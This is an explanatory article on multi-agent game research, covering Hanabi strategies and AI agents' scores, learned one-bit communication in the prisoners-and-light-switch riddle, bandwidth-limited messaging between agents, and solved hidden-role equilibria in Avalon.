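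| Listener | Numbers the listener sees | Calculation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4, 0, 2 | 6 − 6 = 0 | Play card 1 |
| 2nd | 0, 0, 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | Discard card 1 |
| 3rd | 0, 4, 2 | 6 − 6 = 0 | Play card 1 |
| 4th | 0, 4, 0 | 6 − 4 = 2 | Play card 3 |

If the sum is 8 or more, the players use the remainder after dividing by 8. For example, 4, 0, 7 and 1 add up to 12, which leaves 4. The third listener sees a total of 5 and gets 4 − 5 = −1. Adding 8 gives the correct number, 7.

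Four recommendations can form 8^4 = 4,096 combinations, but the hint needs only eight values because each listener already knows three of the four recommendations.

The recommendations can conflict. If two players hold the same playable card, both may receive a recommendation to play it, and the team would lose a life on the second play. Players therefore follow a recommendation to play only if nobody has played a card since the hint, or if one player has and the team has lost fewer than two lives. In a million simulated games, this strategy averaged 23.00 points.

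A second strategy sends information about a card instead of a recommendation. Suppose a card has 16 possible identities, three of which are useless because the team has already played them. The players assign the number 0 to the three useless identities, the numbers 1 to 6 to one identity each, and 7 to the remaining seven. One hint may identify the card, and a second always does if the card is still useful. This strategy averaged 24.68 and never lost a life, but it requires too much bookkeeping for most people. Players who cheated by looking at their own cards and followed simple rules averaged 24.87.

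Cox and colleagues wondered whether a legal strategy could beat the cheating players, and one can. Bard and colleagues report that WTFWThat, a program based on the second strategy, averages 24.89 with five players but only 19.45 with two. With two players there is only one listener, so a sum cannot inform several people at once, and the scheme in the table would offer only two signals, a rank hint and a colour hint.

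### Public beliefs with neural networks

A learning program did better with two players. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) adapted the coordinator from the tiger problem, who knows only what is common knowledge and issues prescriptions.

Cara's private information is Dan's hand, so a prescription for her must assign an action to every hand that Dan might hold. At the start of the game Dan might hold any of millions of hands, and the number of possible prescriptions is exponential in the number of hands.

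The Bayesian action decoder (BAD) avoids listing prescriptions. Its neural network takes the public information and one possible hand, and gives a probability for each action. The choices for different hands are independent. With ten possible hands and three actions, there are 3^10 = 59,049 prescriptions, but the network needs to produce only 30 probabilities.

Independence has a drawback during learning. Suppose two codes are equally good: "red" for hand A and "yellow" for hand B, or the reverse. Suppose also that the network gives each colour a probability of 1/2 for each hand. Half the prescriptions it produces then use the same colour for both hands and convey nothing, although the network can still settle on either code.

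The players draw the prescription using a random seed that they all know. When Cara acts, everyone can therefore rule out the hands for which the prescription would have led her to act differently. The probabilities of the remaining hands make up the public belief. A two-player game can start with 6.2 × 10^13 combinations of hands, so BAD stores separate probabilities for each card and updates them from a sample of thousands of hands.

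BAD averaged 24.17 points, or 23.92 under the rule that a team with no lives left scores 0. Without that rule, an ordinary network with memory that received only the literal probabilities averaged 23.92. The explicit public belief therefore added about a quarter of a point and raised the share of perfect games from 47.5% to 58.6%.

BAD's players also developed a convention in which, after one player hinted "red" or "yellow", the other played their newest card more than 80% of the time, whichever cards the hint had pointed out. Foerster and colleagues estimate that conventions provided about 40% of the information the players had about their own cards.

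### Searching during play

A team can also improve an existing strategy while it plays. Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, call their method SPARTA. The players start with an agreed strategy, the blueprint. In the simplest version, only Cara searches:

1. She lists the hands she could hold, given the hints and what Dan's moves mean under the blueprint.
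2. For each action available to her, she simulates many ways the game could continue if both players follow the blueprint afterwards.
3. She chooses the action with the highest average score.

The blueprint's own action is one of the options, so the search can lower the team's expected score only through sampling error. Lerer and colleagues prove that this error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of simulations.

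If Dan also searched, he would need to know why Cara made her moves. Those moves may no longer follow the blueprint, so he would have to repeat her search for every hand of his that she might have seen. That could mean nearly 10 million searches for one move. The players therefore agree on a limit, such as 10,000 hands, and Dan follows the blueprint until later moves have ruled out enough hands for him to repeat her searches. With this limit, the players could search on 86% of turns, compared with half when only one of them searches.

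SPARTA raised the best two-player score from 24.08 to 24.61. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports scores of 24.23 for a blueprint without search, 24.57 with one player searching and 24.61 with both, so most of the gain comes from the first searcher. Because looking one move further ahead would require comparing about 20^20 joint policies, the paper instead retrains the network briefly during play. This scored 24.62 in the normal game and helped much more in a harder version with only two hints.

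The table compares programs that play with copies of themselves. The last row comes from *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) and the others from Bard and colleagues.

| Program | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-written rules) | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
| WTFWThat (hat-guessing code) | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| ACHA (ordinary reinforcement learning) | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
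| BAD | 23.92 | – | – | – |
| Best program with search | 24.62 | 24.83 | 24.96 | 24.94 |

For three or more players, the best program adds SPARTA to the hat-guessing code. ACHA, which had to learn its own conventions, did worst with five players, where each hint in the hat-guessing code informs the most players.

### Private codes and unfamiliar partners

These scores depend on every player knowing the same code. Bard and colleagues trained ACHA many times with different random seeds, then paired the resulting agents. Agents that scored 20 or more with copies of themselves scored far lower with each other, and some scored almost nothing. One agent used colour hints to tell its partner to discard the fourth card, while another used different colours to show which card to play.

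Such codes are arbitrary, since "red" could have meant what "blue" does. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) uses this symmetry to prevent them. In each training game, one of the two players sees the colours randomly swapped, as *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) explains. When Cara hints "red", Dan may see "green". He sees "red" in only a fifth of games, so a code that gives "red" a special meaning usually fails and the agents don't learn it.

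Ranks are not interchangeable, because players need the 1s before the 2s, so agents can still use conventions about ranks. Agents trained by other-play usually hint the rank of a playable card, and the partner plays it without knowing its colour. Two groups that train agents independently are therefore more likely to arrive at compatible conventions. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) tested this in another game, Yokai, and found that agents from different implementations of other-play cooperated with each other about as well as agents that differed only in their random seeds.

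However, other-play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it cannot remove differences between conventions that do not come from a symmetry. For example, one partner may mark playable cards by colour and another by rank.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) builds conventions from the literal meanings of hints. At level 1, Dan interprets every past hint as if a player acting at random had given it, so he learns only which cards match the hint. But he assumes that future moves will follow the strategy he is learning. Cara already tends to hint playable cards at this level, since Dan is more likely to play a card he knows more about. At level 2, Dan interprets hints as coming from a level-1 player, so he can conclude that a hinted card is probably playable. At each further level, he interprets hints as coming from a player one level below.

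In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026), level-5 agents averaged 24.16 points when playing with copies of themselves. Their main convention is to play a card as soon as the partner has named its colour. Based on literal information alone, 41.1% of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 0.8% did. The convention gap was 21.7 percentage points at level 5 but only 1.6 at level 1. Level-1 agents use up their hint tokens quickly because they need so much literal information.

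Fukushima and Puphal tested how much this convention matters by stopping the agents from playing such cards immediately. The average score fell by 2.03 points, and the agents often played the cards a turn later. Forbidding them to play any card known only by its colour reduced the score by 5.77 points.

### Tests with human conventions

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, tested how well agents cooperate with partners who use human conventions. Because experiments with people are expensive, they trained networks to stand in for human players, using 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. The networks first learned to imitate the players in those games, then improved through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human play. Three-player teams of networks trained only by imitation lost all their lives in about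 70% of games.

Researchers who enter the challenge may train their agents on 3,079 human games, and the agents then play 1,000 games with the stand-ins. The table gives average scores, counting a game as 0 if the team lost all its lives.

| Partner of the human stand-ins | 2 players | 3 players |
|---|---|---|
| Another stand-in | 22.76 | 20.86 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | – |
| Agent trained to play with an imitator of the released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
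| Other-play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with human conventions explained | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitator of the released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |

Off-belief learning did best with two players, although it used no human games. Other-play's median score was 19, far above its average, because it often cooperated well but sometimes lost all its points. An agent trained with a model that imitated the full collection of human games scored 22.59 with two players, so human data helps if there is enough of it. The stand-ins for human players chose the same action as a person 63% of the time in two-player games. Dizdarević and colleagues still regard games with real people as the final test.

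Fukushima and colleagues analysed an older experiment in which 228 people played with three hand-written programs. People took similar risks with all three. On literal information alone, 38% to 41% of their plays would have failed, but the actual failure rate was 14.4% with the best partner and 34.4% with the worst. The two programs that chose hints by reasoning about how the person would act on them had much larger convention gaps than the third. Two participants made over half of the plays, but the contrast also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's games with different programs.

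Off-belief learning still lacks one important human convention. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 cases in which a person played a card that no hint had pointed out, immediately after a colour hint about a different card. Based only on the literal content of the hints, 69.6% of these plays would have failed, but only 5.7% did. This pattern matches a convention called the finesse, which players on hanab.live teach each other. Level-5 agents rarely make such plays, possibly because each level can interpret a hint only as the level below would have used it.

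Using more conventions did not make people better players overall. The human pairs averaged 18.52 points, well below the level-5 agents.

### Language models

Language models have been trained on text about Hanabi, but usually not specifically to play it. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models. Each model played in teams of two to five copies of itself, with ten games for each team size. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced human players. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results do not show how well the newest ones play.

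Models trained to reason at length generally scored above 13, and the others below 10. When the prompt listed every card's possible identities and gave strategic advice, most reasoning models improved, but most non-reasoning models got worse. Four of the best models also played without this list and had to keep their own notes from turn to turn. Their scores fell by 1.2 to 3.7 points, so part of their difficulty was keeping track of the game.

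DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points with a copy of itself, compared with 5.43 with the human stand-ins. Both the partners and the scoring differed, because Ramesh and colleagues let teams keep their points after losing all their lives. At least half of R1's two-player games with the stand-ins scored 0.

A mixed team of language models did not show the collapse in score that the ACHA pairs had. When one copy of Grok-3-mini, which averaged 14.9, joined a team of o4-mini models, which averaged 11.3, the team scored between those two averages. Ramesh and colleagues tested only this combination, and both models had learned from human text, which may have led them to interpret hints similarly.

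Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model, with four billion parameters, on Hanabi using another language model's ratings of possible moves. The small model's average score rose from about 4.8 to 12.3. It also improved at a game in which ten agents must choose numbers that add up to a hidden target without seeing each other's choices. Its teams won about 72% of these games, up from 61%.

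## Prisoners and a light switch: learning to use a one-bit channel

Hanabi limits how many hints a team can give. In the switch riddle, the team's only channel is a light that is on or off, so each visitor can leave just one bit.

A group of prisoners can agree on a plan before guards lock them in separate cells. Each day, a guard picks one prisoner at random, possibly the same one as before, and takes him to a room with a light that is initially off. The visitor sees the light and can switch it on or off. He can also announce that every prisoner has now visited the room. They all go free if he is right and die if he is wrong.

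### Counting with one light

*One Hundred Prisoners and a Lightbulb*, by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and Wu, describes the classic solution. The prisoners appoint one of them as the counter. Everyone else turns the light on the first time they find it off, and otherwise leaves it alone. Only the counter turns it off, and each time the counter finds it on, they count one more prisoner as having visited. With n prisoners, the counter makes the announcement when they find the light on for the (n − 1)th time.

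The table shows an example with three prisoners, in which Cara is the counter. The last column shows a faster rule that learning agents discovered.

| Day | Visitor | Counting protocol | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dan | Turns the light on | Turns the light on |
| 2 | Ella | Finds it on and does nothing | Is new, so leaves it on |
| 3 | Cara | Turns it off and counts one | Is new and finds it on, so announces |
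| 4 | Dan | Has already signalled, so leaves it off | – |
| 5 | Ella | Turns it on | – |
| 6 | Cara | Finds it on a second time and announces | – |

Three prisoners need an average of 10.5 days to finish counting, although it takes an average of only 5.5 days for all of them to visit the room. With 100 prisoners, counting takes an average of 10,418 days, or about 28.5 years.

The learned rule is faster because the prisoners know the date, so the light can mean different things on different days. On day 2, the visitor turns the light off if he also came on day 1, and otherwise leaves it on. From then on, "off" means that one prisoner has visited and "on" means that two have. A new visitor who finds the light off turns it on, and one who finds it on makes the announcement. Returning visitors do nothing.

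Knowing the date also helps larger groups. In one scheme, a lit lamp is worth one point in the first stage, two in the next and then four, so one visit can pass on the results of several earlier ones. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues report that such schemes reduce the time for 100 prisoners to about ten years. *100 prisoners and a lightbulb* (Majerech, 2022) describes a strategy that averages fewer than 3,390 visits, or a little over nine years, though the minimum is not known.

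### How many strategies there are

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) turned the riddle into a learning problem with a deadline of 4n − 6 days. The team scores 1 for a correct announcement, −1 for a false one and 0 if nobody makes one.

On any day, a prisoner is in his cell, in the room with the light on, or in the room with it off, so by day t he can have any of 3^t histories. Foerster and colleagues allow four choices for each history, because he can announce or not and leave the light on or off. For four prisoners and ten days, this gives 4^354,288 joint strategies, a number with more than 213,000 digits. The count includes choices for days when a prisoner is in his cell and can do nothing, and excluding them still leaves 4^236,192 joint strategies.

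With three prisoners and a six-day deadline, the guard can choose the visitors in 3^6 = 729 ways. All three prisoners visit in 540 of these. The learned rule succeeds in all 540 and never leads to a false announcement, so its average score of 0.74 is the best possible. The counting protocol finishes in time in only 122 of the 729. Always announcing on the last day, without using the light, scores (540 − 189)/729 = 0.48.

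### Messages as actions

Foerster and colleagues' first method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats sending a message as another action. Each agent has a neural network with memory that takes as input what the agent observes, the last message it received and its own last action. The network estimates the value of each ordinary action and, separately, of each message. The agent usually picks the action and the message with the highest estimates, but sometimes picks at random to explore. The training program then adjusts the estimates to fit the rewards.

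Learning to communicate is difficult because a message gains the team nothing until someone understands it. Suppose Cara and Dan each see a random bit, Cara can send Dan one bit, and Dan must say whether their two random bits match. The pair gains a point if he is right and loses one if he is wrong. Until Dan has learned to use Cara's message, the pair scores 0 on average whatever she sends, so the rewards give her no reason to prefer an informative message.

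### Passing corrections through the channel

The second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), relies on the fact that agents can exchange more information in training than in play. It uses backpropagation, the standard way of training a neural network, which works backwards from an error to calculate how each number in the network contributed to it. DIAL extends this calculation from the receiver's network to the sender's:

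1. During training, Cara's network produces a real number as its message, instead of choosing between on and off.
2. The program adds random noise to this number and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.
3. Dan's network uses the result to estimate the value of each of his actions.
4. The program compares the estimate for his chosen action with the reward that follows. It works backwards through Dan's network to find how a slightly higher or lower message would have changed the error, and adjusts both networks.
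5. After training, Cara sends 1 if her network's number is positive and 0 otherwise.

In the matching game, Cara's message slightly shifts Dan's estimates even before he has learned to use it. The size and direction of the shift depend on his own bit and action. As a result, the corrections to Cara's network don't necessarily cancel out over many games, even though the scores do.

The noise stops the agents from relying on real-valued messages, which they won't be able to send later. A real number can carry far more than one bit, so Cara could learn to send 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with three different meanings, and rounding would then destroy her code. With enough noise, Dan can reliably distinguish only two messages, so Cara does best to send large positive or negative numbers, which the squeezing step turns into values near 1 or 0 despite the noise. In the switch riddle, messages formed two separate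 groups with noise and one central group without it. Foerster and colleagues found noise essential for successful training.

### Results for three and four prisoners

With three prisoners, both methods learned an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes. DIAL was fastest when all the agents shared one network. The network also received each agent's number, so the agents could still play different roles. With four prisoners, this version of DIAL again did best, while RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents without a channel. Agents that learn separately must each arrive at the same code, whereas any improvement to a shared network reaches all the agents at once.

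*Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), an earlier paper by the same group, gives more detail about four prisoners. Using a method similar to RIAL with a shared network, most training runs approached 90% of the best possible score, but some did little better than announcing on the last day. The agents usually used the light to show whether two or three prisoners had visited. The fourth to visit always made the announcement, but about 5% of the time someone announced too early. The counting protocol never leads to a false announcement, but the scoring rewards a good average rather than certainty.

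### What each extra bit adds

A message of c bits multiplies each agent's choices by 2^c, so a team of n agents has 2^(cn) times as many joint choices. But the messages also let each agent know more about what the others have seen.

Another game from Foerster and colleagues shows both effects. Two agents each see a handwritten digit from 0 to 9 and must guess the other's. In the table, the agents can send c bits at once, using a code that assigns a message to each digit.

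| Bits | Messages | Joint choices per step | Possible codes for one sender | Best chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 400 | 1,024 | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 1,600 | about 1 million | 40% |
| 3 | 8 | 6,400 | about 1 billion | 80% |
| 4 | 16 | 25,600 | about 1 trillion | 100% |
| 5 | 32 | 102,400 | about 1 quadrillion | 100% |

The fifth bit only makes the search harder. In the actual experiment, the agents sent the four bits one at a time. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, and RIAL failed to learn.

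DIAL also needs fewer network outputs than RIAL for longer messages. With ten actions and four-bit messages, a network with one output for every combination of action and message would need 160. RIAL estimates actions and messages separately, so it needs 10 + 16 = 26. DIAL needs only one output per message bit in addition to the ten for actions, or 14 in total.

### Whom to address, when to speak and how to compress

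Later researchers mostly kept DIAL's idea of training through the channel but let agents send long lists of numbers. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, describe several ways to limit the traffic:

- **Whom to address.** In an early method, CommNet, each agent receives an average of the others' internal states. TarMAC lets receivers give more weight to the messages that matter to them, and CommFormer learns a fixed network of links between agents.
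- **When to speak.** IC3Net gives each agent a gate that can block its messages. SchedNet lets only some of the agents transmit at each step.
- **How to compress.** An agent can send fewer numbers or use fewer bits for each.

A gate reduces communication only if the agents have a reason to close it. Canesse and colleagues found that IC3Net's gates stayed open in cooperative tasks, where sending messages carried no penalty. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes a method that turns the bandwidth limit into a penalty, as in the version of the tiger problem that penalizes messages, so agents send them only when necessary.

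To compare methods fairly, Canesse and colleagues gave each the same communication budget, defined as the share of the team an agent addresses, multiplied by the number of message rounds per step and the number of values in each message. With a budget of 64, an agent can send 64 values to everyone or 128 values to half the team in one round. The table shows results with this budget for two tasks. In the first, agents with a limited view search for a stationary target. In the second, cars that cannot see each other must cross a junction without colliding.

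| Method | Steps to reach the target (fewer is better) | Successful crossings |
|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 24.8 | 77.0% |
| IC3Net | 20.1 | 80.6% |
| TarMAC | 17.9 | 71.0% |
| CommFormer | 14.1 | 96.0% |
| SLIM | 12.6 | 97.2% |

SLIM is Canesse and colleagues' own method. In several older designs, the agent sends the same list of numbers that it uses to choose its actions, so shortening the message also makes its choices worse. SLIM separates the message from the numbers used to choose actions. As the budget fell towards a single value, SLIM's performance declined only slightly, while most of the other methods got much worse.

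The evidence for this design is stronger at small budgets than in the table. SLIM's lead over CommFormer at the junction is smaller than the variation between CommFormer's four training runs. In the search task, SLIM also kept a record of all past messages, which improved its results separately from the design.

A limit of one value still allows many more bits than a light switch, because programs typically store such a value in 32 bits. Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning what to say and how precisely*, penalise the number of bits instead. The sender adds random noise to a value, rounds the result to a whole number, and encodes smaller numbers in fewer bits. The receiver subtracts the same noise, which it can reproduce because the two share a random number generator. Corrections can then pass back to the sender as in DIAL, even though the channel carries only whole numbers.

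In a test on a grid of 64 squares, a speaker told a listener which square to visit. The agents learned to use an average of 0.25 bits for the most common goal, usually by staying silent, and about 16 bits for the rarest. The learned code averaged 4.75 bits, more than the three bits a fixed code would have needed, since only six squares were ever goals. Kapoor and colleagues instead compare it with the six bits needed to name any square on the grid. The method did better in larger tasks, where adding it to four existing systems reduced their traffic more than tenfold without harming performance.

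In *Bandwidth-constrained Variational Message Encoding for Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Duan and Yu (2025) reduced the number of values per message by 67–83% with similar or better results. But shorter messages do not necessarily help when some get lost, because each short message may contain information the receiver needs. In *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wittner (2026) reviewed 29 publications and concluded that no method is best for every problem.

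### Messages that nobody uses

Agents may send informative messages that have no effect on the agents that receive them. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which messages depend on what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what the receiver does.

The researchers trained pairs of agents on one-shot games whose payoffs changed every round. Both agents saw all the payoffs, exchanged messages and then acted. The messages revealed something about the sender's next action, which looked like communication. But when the researchers replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it, the senders' original messages remained just as informative. The table shows how much the original messages revealed in games with two actions per player, where 0 means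 nothing.

| Training | Information about the sender's next action |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 |
| Receiver sees random messages | 0.198 |
| No training of the message output | 0.171 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 |

The link between messages and actions was a side effect of using one network to choose both. To choose good actions, the network had to group situations by their best action, and its messages then differed between those groups even without any training of the messages. The receivers had little use for the messages because they could already predict the other agent's likely action from the payoffs.

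Comparing messages with the receiver's actions over many games can also mislead. Suppose Cara always announces her action truthfully and Dan always chooses the best reply. If the payoffs change from game to game, Dan may choose each action equally often after each announcement. His actions would then appear unrelated to her messages, although he relies on every one.

Lowe and colleagues therefore test for causal influence. They keep the game fixed, replace the message with each possible alternative and check whether the receiver's action probabilities change. The message made almost no difference in 89% of the games with two actions per player and 99.9% of those with eight. The agents in these games had partly conflicting interests, so the experiment does not show how often the problem arises in teams.

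*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak requirement, since any change in behaviour counts, even an unhelpful one. To find out whether a channel is useful, Lowe and colleagues recommend training one team with it and another without it, then comparing their rewards. Cutting the channel after training is less reliable because unfamiliar inputs alone may make a network fail.

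The earlier paper on the switch riddle makes such a comparison, between teams with a working switch and teams with a disabled one. The two did equally well for about 3,500 episodes. Then the teams with a working switch pulled ahead, and only they did better than announcing on the last day. The three-prisoner rule also passes the causal test, because from day 3 a new visitor announces if the light is on and turns it on if it is off.

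## Avalon: public discussion with hidden opponents in the group

In the board game The Resistance: Avalon, players can talk as much as they like, but some of the listeners are secret opponents. This differs from the light switch puzzle, where the prisoners could trust each other but could leave only one bit of information.

Suppose Cara, Dan and Ella are loyal, and Otto and Petra are infiltrators. The infiltrators know everyone's role, while each loyal player knows only their own. The game has up to five missions. For each one, a leader proposes which players should go, and the whole group discusses the proposal and votes on it openly. If a majority approves, those players go on the mission, and any infiltrator among them can secretly make it fail. If the group rejects four proposals, the fifth goes ahead without a vote. The loyal team wins after three successful missions, and the infiltrators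 win after three failed ones.

Optional roles complicate this. Merlin is a loyal player who knows who the infiltrators are, except for one with the role of Mordred. The infiltrators win if they correctly name Merlin at the end, even after three successes, so Merlin must help without standing out. Percival, another loyal player, knows which two players are Merlin and the infiltrator Morgana, but not which is which.

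### Why the loyal players cannot plan in secret

In a TMECor, teammates secretly draw a joint plan before play. Loyal Avalon players can't do this, because the group can only meet before roles are assigned. If all five players agree on a code then, Otto and Petra know it too.

A code that everyone knows can still help loyal players. *The Vote-Left Equilibrium* (2026) analyses The Traitors, a television game in which players vote to remove suspected infiltrators. If loyal players vote at random, the infiltrators can coordinate their votes unnoticed. But if everyone agrees to vote for the player on their left, anyone who votes differently stands out.

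*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the best result for the loyal team by splitting each player into two characters, such as Cara-if-loyal and Cara-if-infiltrator. The ten characters form two fixed teams, but observers cannot tell which of Cara's characters is acting or speaking. The hidden-role equilibrium is the TME of this new game, with as many rounds of messages as the loyal team wants. The loyal characters choose their strategies first, and the infiltrators respond knowing those strategies.

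This order is essential. If the infiltrators had to commit first, the loyal players could choose a long random password and all announce it at the start. Otto and Petra could not have planned for it, so they would expose themselves at once.

A small amount of shared randomness can have the same effect. Suppose three players receive two loyal cards and one infiltrator card, then elect a winner. The infiltrator can talk exactly like a loyal player, so the loyal team wins at most two-thirds of the time. Now suppose the loyal cards carry the numbers 1 and 2, and everyone announces a number. The infiltrator can copy only one of these numbers, so the player with the unique number must be loyal, and the team always wins by electing that player. Some loyal cards in a typical Avalon deck do differ, but players ignore this by convention.

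### Silence, public talk and private talk

An n-player version of matching pennies shows how much the type of communication matters. One randomly chosen player is an infiltrator, and the loyal team wins only if all n pennies match.

With four players and no communication, the loyal team can guarantee a 1/8 chance of winning. Public talk does not help, because the infiltrator hears everything too. Given what everyone has heard, the three loyal players' choices are independent, so the probabilities of three heads and three tails cannot both exceed 1/8. As in the earlier versions of the game, the infiltrator can pick the less likely side.

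Private talk raises the guarantee to 1/5. Suppose first that a trusted mediator can speak to each player privately. She picks at random from ten patterns: all heads, all tails, and the eight patterns in which one penny differs from the rest. She then tells each player only the side for their own penny.

If she tells the infiltrator "heads", five patterns are equally likely. In three of them, one loyal player has tails and the others have heads, so the team has already failed. In the fourth, all the loyal players have heads, and the infiltrator must switch to tails to stop them. In the fifth, they all have tails, and the infiltrator must stay with heads. The infiltrator can't tell the last two apart, so the team wins one time in five whatever the infiltrator does.

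In general, the value is 1/2^(n−1) without private talk and 1/(n + 1) with it. For ten players, that is 1/512 compared with 1/11.

### How a group can replace the mediator

The players don't need a real mediator because they can compute her instructions together using two cryptographic tools. The first is secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing about it until enough players combine them.

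For example, the secret number 4 can be the starting height of a line that rises by 3 at each step. Cara receives 7, the height after one step; Dan receives 10, the height after two; and Ella receives 13, the height after three. Any two of them can work out the line and the secret from their heights, but one height alone fits a line with any starting height. With five players, a curve that takes three points to determine can protect the secret from two infiltrators.

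The second tool, secure multi-party computation, lets the players calculate with secrets shared this way. Suppose they share a second number, 2, as the heights 3, 4 and 5. If each player adds their two pieces, the results are 10, 14 and 18, which are the pieces of 6, the sum of the two secrets. No one has learned either secret. Players can multiply secrets with a similar but longer procedure, and any calculation can be built from additions and multiplications. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock, and include checks against false pieces.

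The players keep the mediator's memory in this divided form. At each step they enter their private information, and the joint calculation gives each player one instruction. Carminati and colleagues prove that this works as well as a real mediator, apart from an error that the players can make as small as they like, under these conditions:

- Infiltrators make up less than half the group.
- Every pair of players has a private channel, and everyone can also speak publicly.
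- Messages arrive on time, and recipients know who sent them.

If the infiltrators have limited computing power, the players can create the private channels themselves by exchanging encryption keys in public. Carminati and colleagues assume unlimited computing power, so they treat public and private talk as different problems.

### Why this makes the game tractable

Without this result, a search for the best strategy would have to consider every possible conversation. With a mediator, the loyal players lose nothing by truthfully reporting all they know and following her instructions. Infiltrators may lie, but only by sending reports that a loyal player could also have sent, since any other message would expose them.

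If the infiltrators act as one player, the result is an ordinary two-player zero-sum game between the mediator and one adversary. If the original game has |H| positions and k infiltrators, the two-player game has at most |H|^(k+1) positions, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time when k is fixed.

Five-player Avalon has more than 10^56 information sets, so it needs further simplification. The mediator can choose every mission team herself, because the loyal majority will vote for her choice. She never needs to send a team that must contain an infiltrator, and she can always include players she knows to be loyal. The five missions involve two, three, two, three and three players. Carminati and colleagues show that treating both two-player missions as automatic successes does not change the game's value.

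These steps reduce even the largest solved version to about 180 million endings. A variant of counterfactual regret minimisation came within 0.001 of the solution in less than ten minutes, but finding the exact fractions took hours or tens of hours.

### The exact results

The table shows how often the loyal team wins when both sides play optimally. The last two columns divide the five-player result into its two stages.

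| Special roles | Loyal team wins, 5 players | Loyal team wins, 6 players | Three missions succeed, 5 players | Infiltrators then name Merlin, 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 33.3% | 30.0% | – |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 75.0% | 100% | 33.3% |
| Merlin and Mordred | 41.0% | 52.5% | 66.9% | 38.7% |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 27.8% | 29.1% | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 55.8% | too large to solve | 90.5% | 38.3% |

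The first five-player result is easy to check. With the small missions counted as successes, the loyal team needs one more success from three missions of three players each. The infiltrators sabotage every mission they join, so the mediator must find the only fully loyal trio among the ten possible. With three attempts, the loyal team's chance of winning is 3/10.

Merlin can privately tell the mediator which trio is loyal. The infiltrators, Otto and Petra, can both pretend to be Merlin and name false trios, but the mediator then has at most three trios to try on three missions, so one mission always succeeds. The infiltrators don't learn who gave the true report, and can only guess which of the three loyal players is Merlin. *Mechanically Solving Avalon* (Ben, 2017) points out that they can always guess at random, so no strategy lets the loyal players win more than two games in three.

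If both infiltrators are Mordreds, Merlin knows nothing about them. She can still help by telling the mediator who she is, since this identifies one loyal player. The value is therefore 5/18, or 27.8%, rather than the 20% that would result if a random guess at Merlin's identity were the only change to the 30%.

Suppose Cara is Merlin and only she makes this claim. The mediator picks another player at random as a decoy and sends Cara and the decoy on all three missions, with a different third player each time. Cara's two loyal teammates could be any of six pairs, and the missions cover three of them, so the chance that one of the missions succeeds is one half.

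If the first mission succeeds, which has probability 1/6, the infiltrators must guess which of three players is Merlin. If a later one succeeds, which has probability 1/3, they must guess between Cara and the decoy. The team therefore wins with probability 1/6 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/18. The infiltrators gain nothing by also claiming to be Merlin.

Most of the other solutions mix many plans and are hard to interpret. With one Mordred, for example, the exact five-player value is 731/1782. All these values assume private channels, so players who can talk only in public can guarantee no more, and perhaps less.

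In *InMind* (2025), the infiltrators correctly named Merlin in 41% of the 22 recorded games that reached this stage. That is close to the optimal rates in the table, but the sample is small.

### Where the problem stays hard

The fast method requires private talk and infiltrators who act as one player. Avalon with five or six players meets the second condition because the infiltrators know each other's roles and do just as well without knowing each other's instructions. The table shows what happens in other games with a fixed number of players and a minority of infiltrators.

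| | No talk | Public talk | Private talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltrators act as one player | NP-complete | NP-hard | Polynomial time |
| Infiltrators act separately | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-hard | coNP-hard |

coNP is the counterpart of NP for problems where a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no". If players can talk privately and the infiltrators act separately, the problem stays hard because the loyal team can send the infiltrators different messages. The infiltrators then have to coordinate with different information, like the teams in earlier sections.

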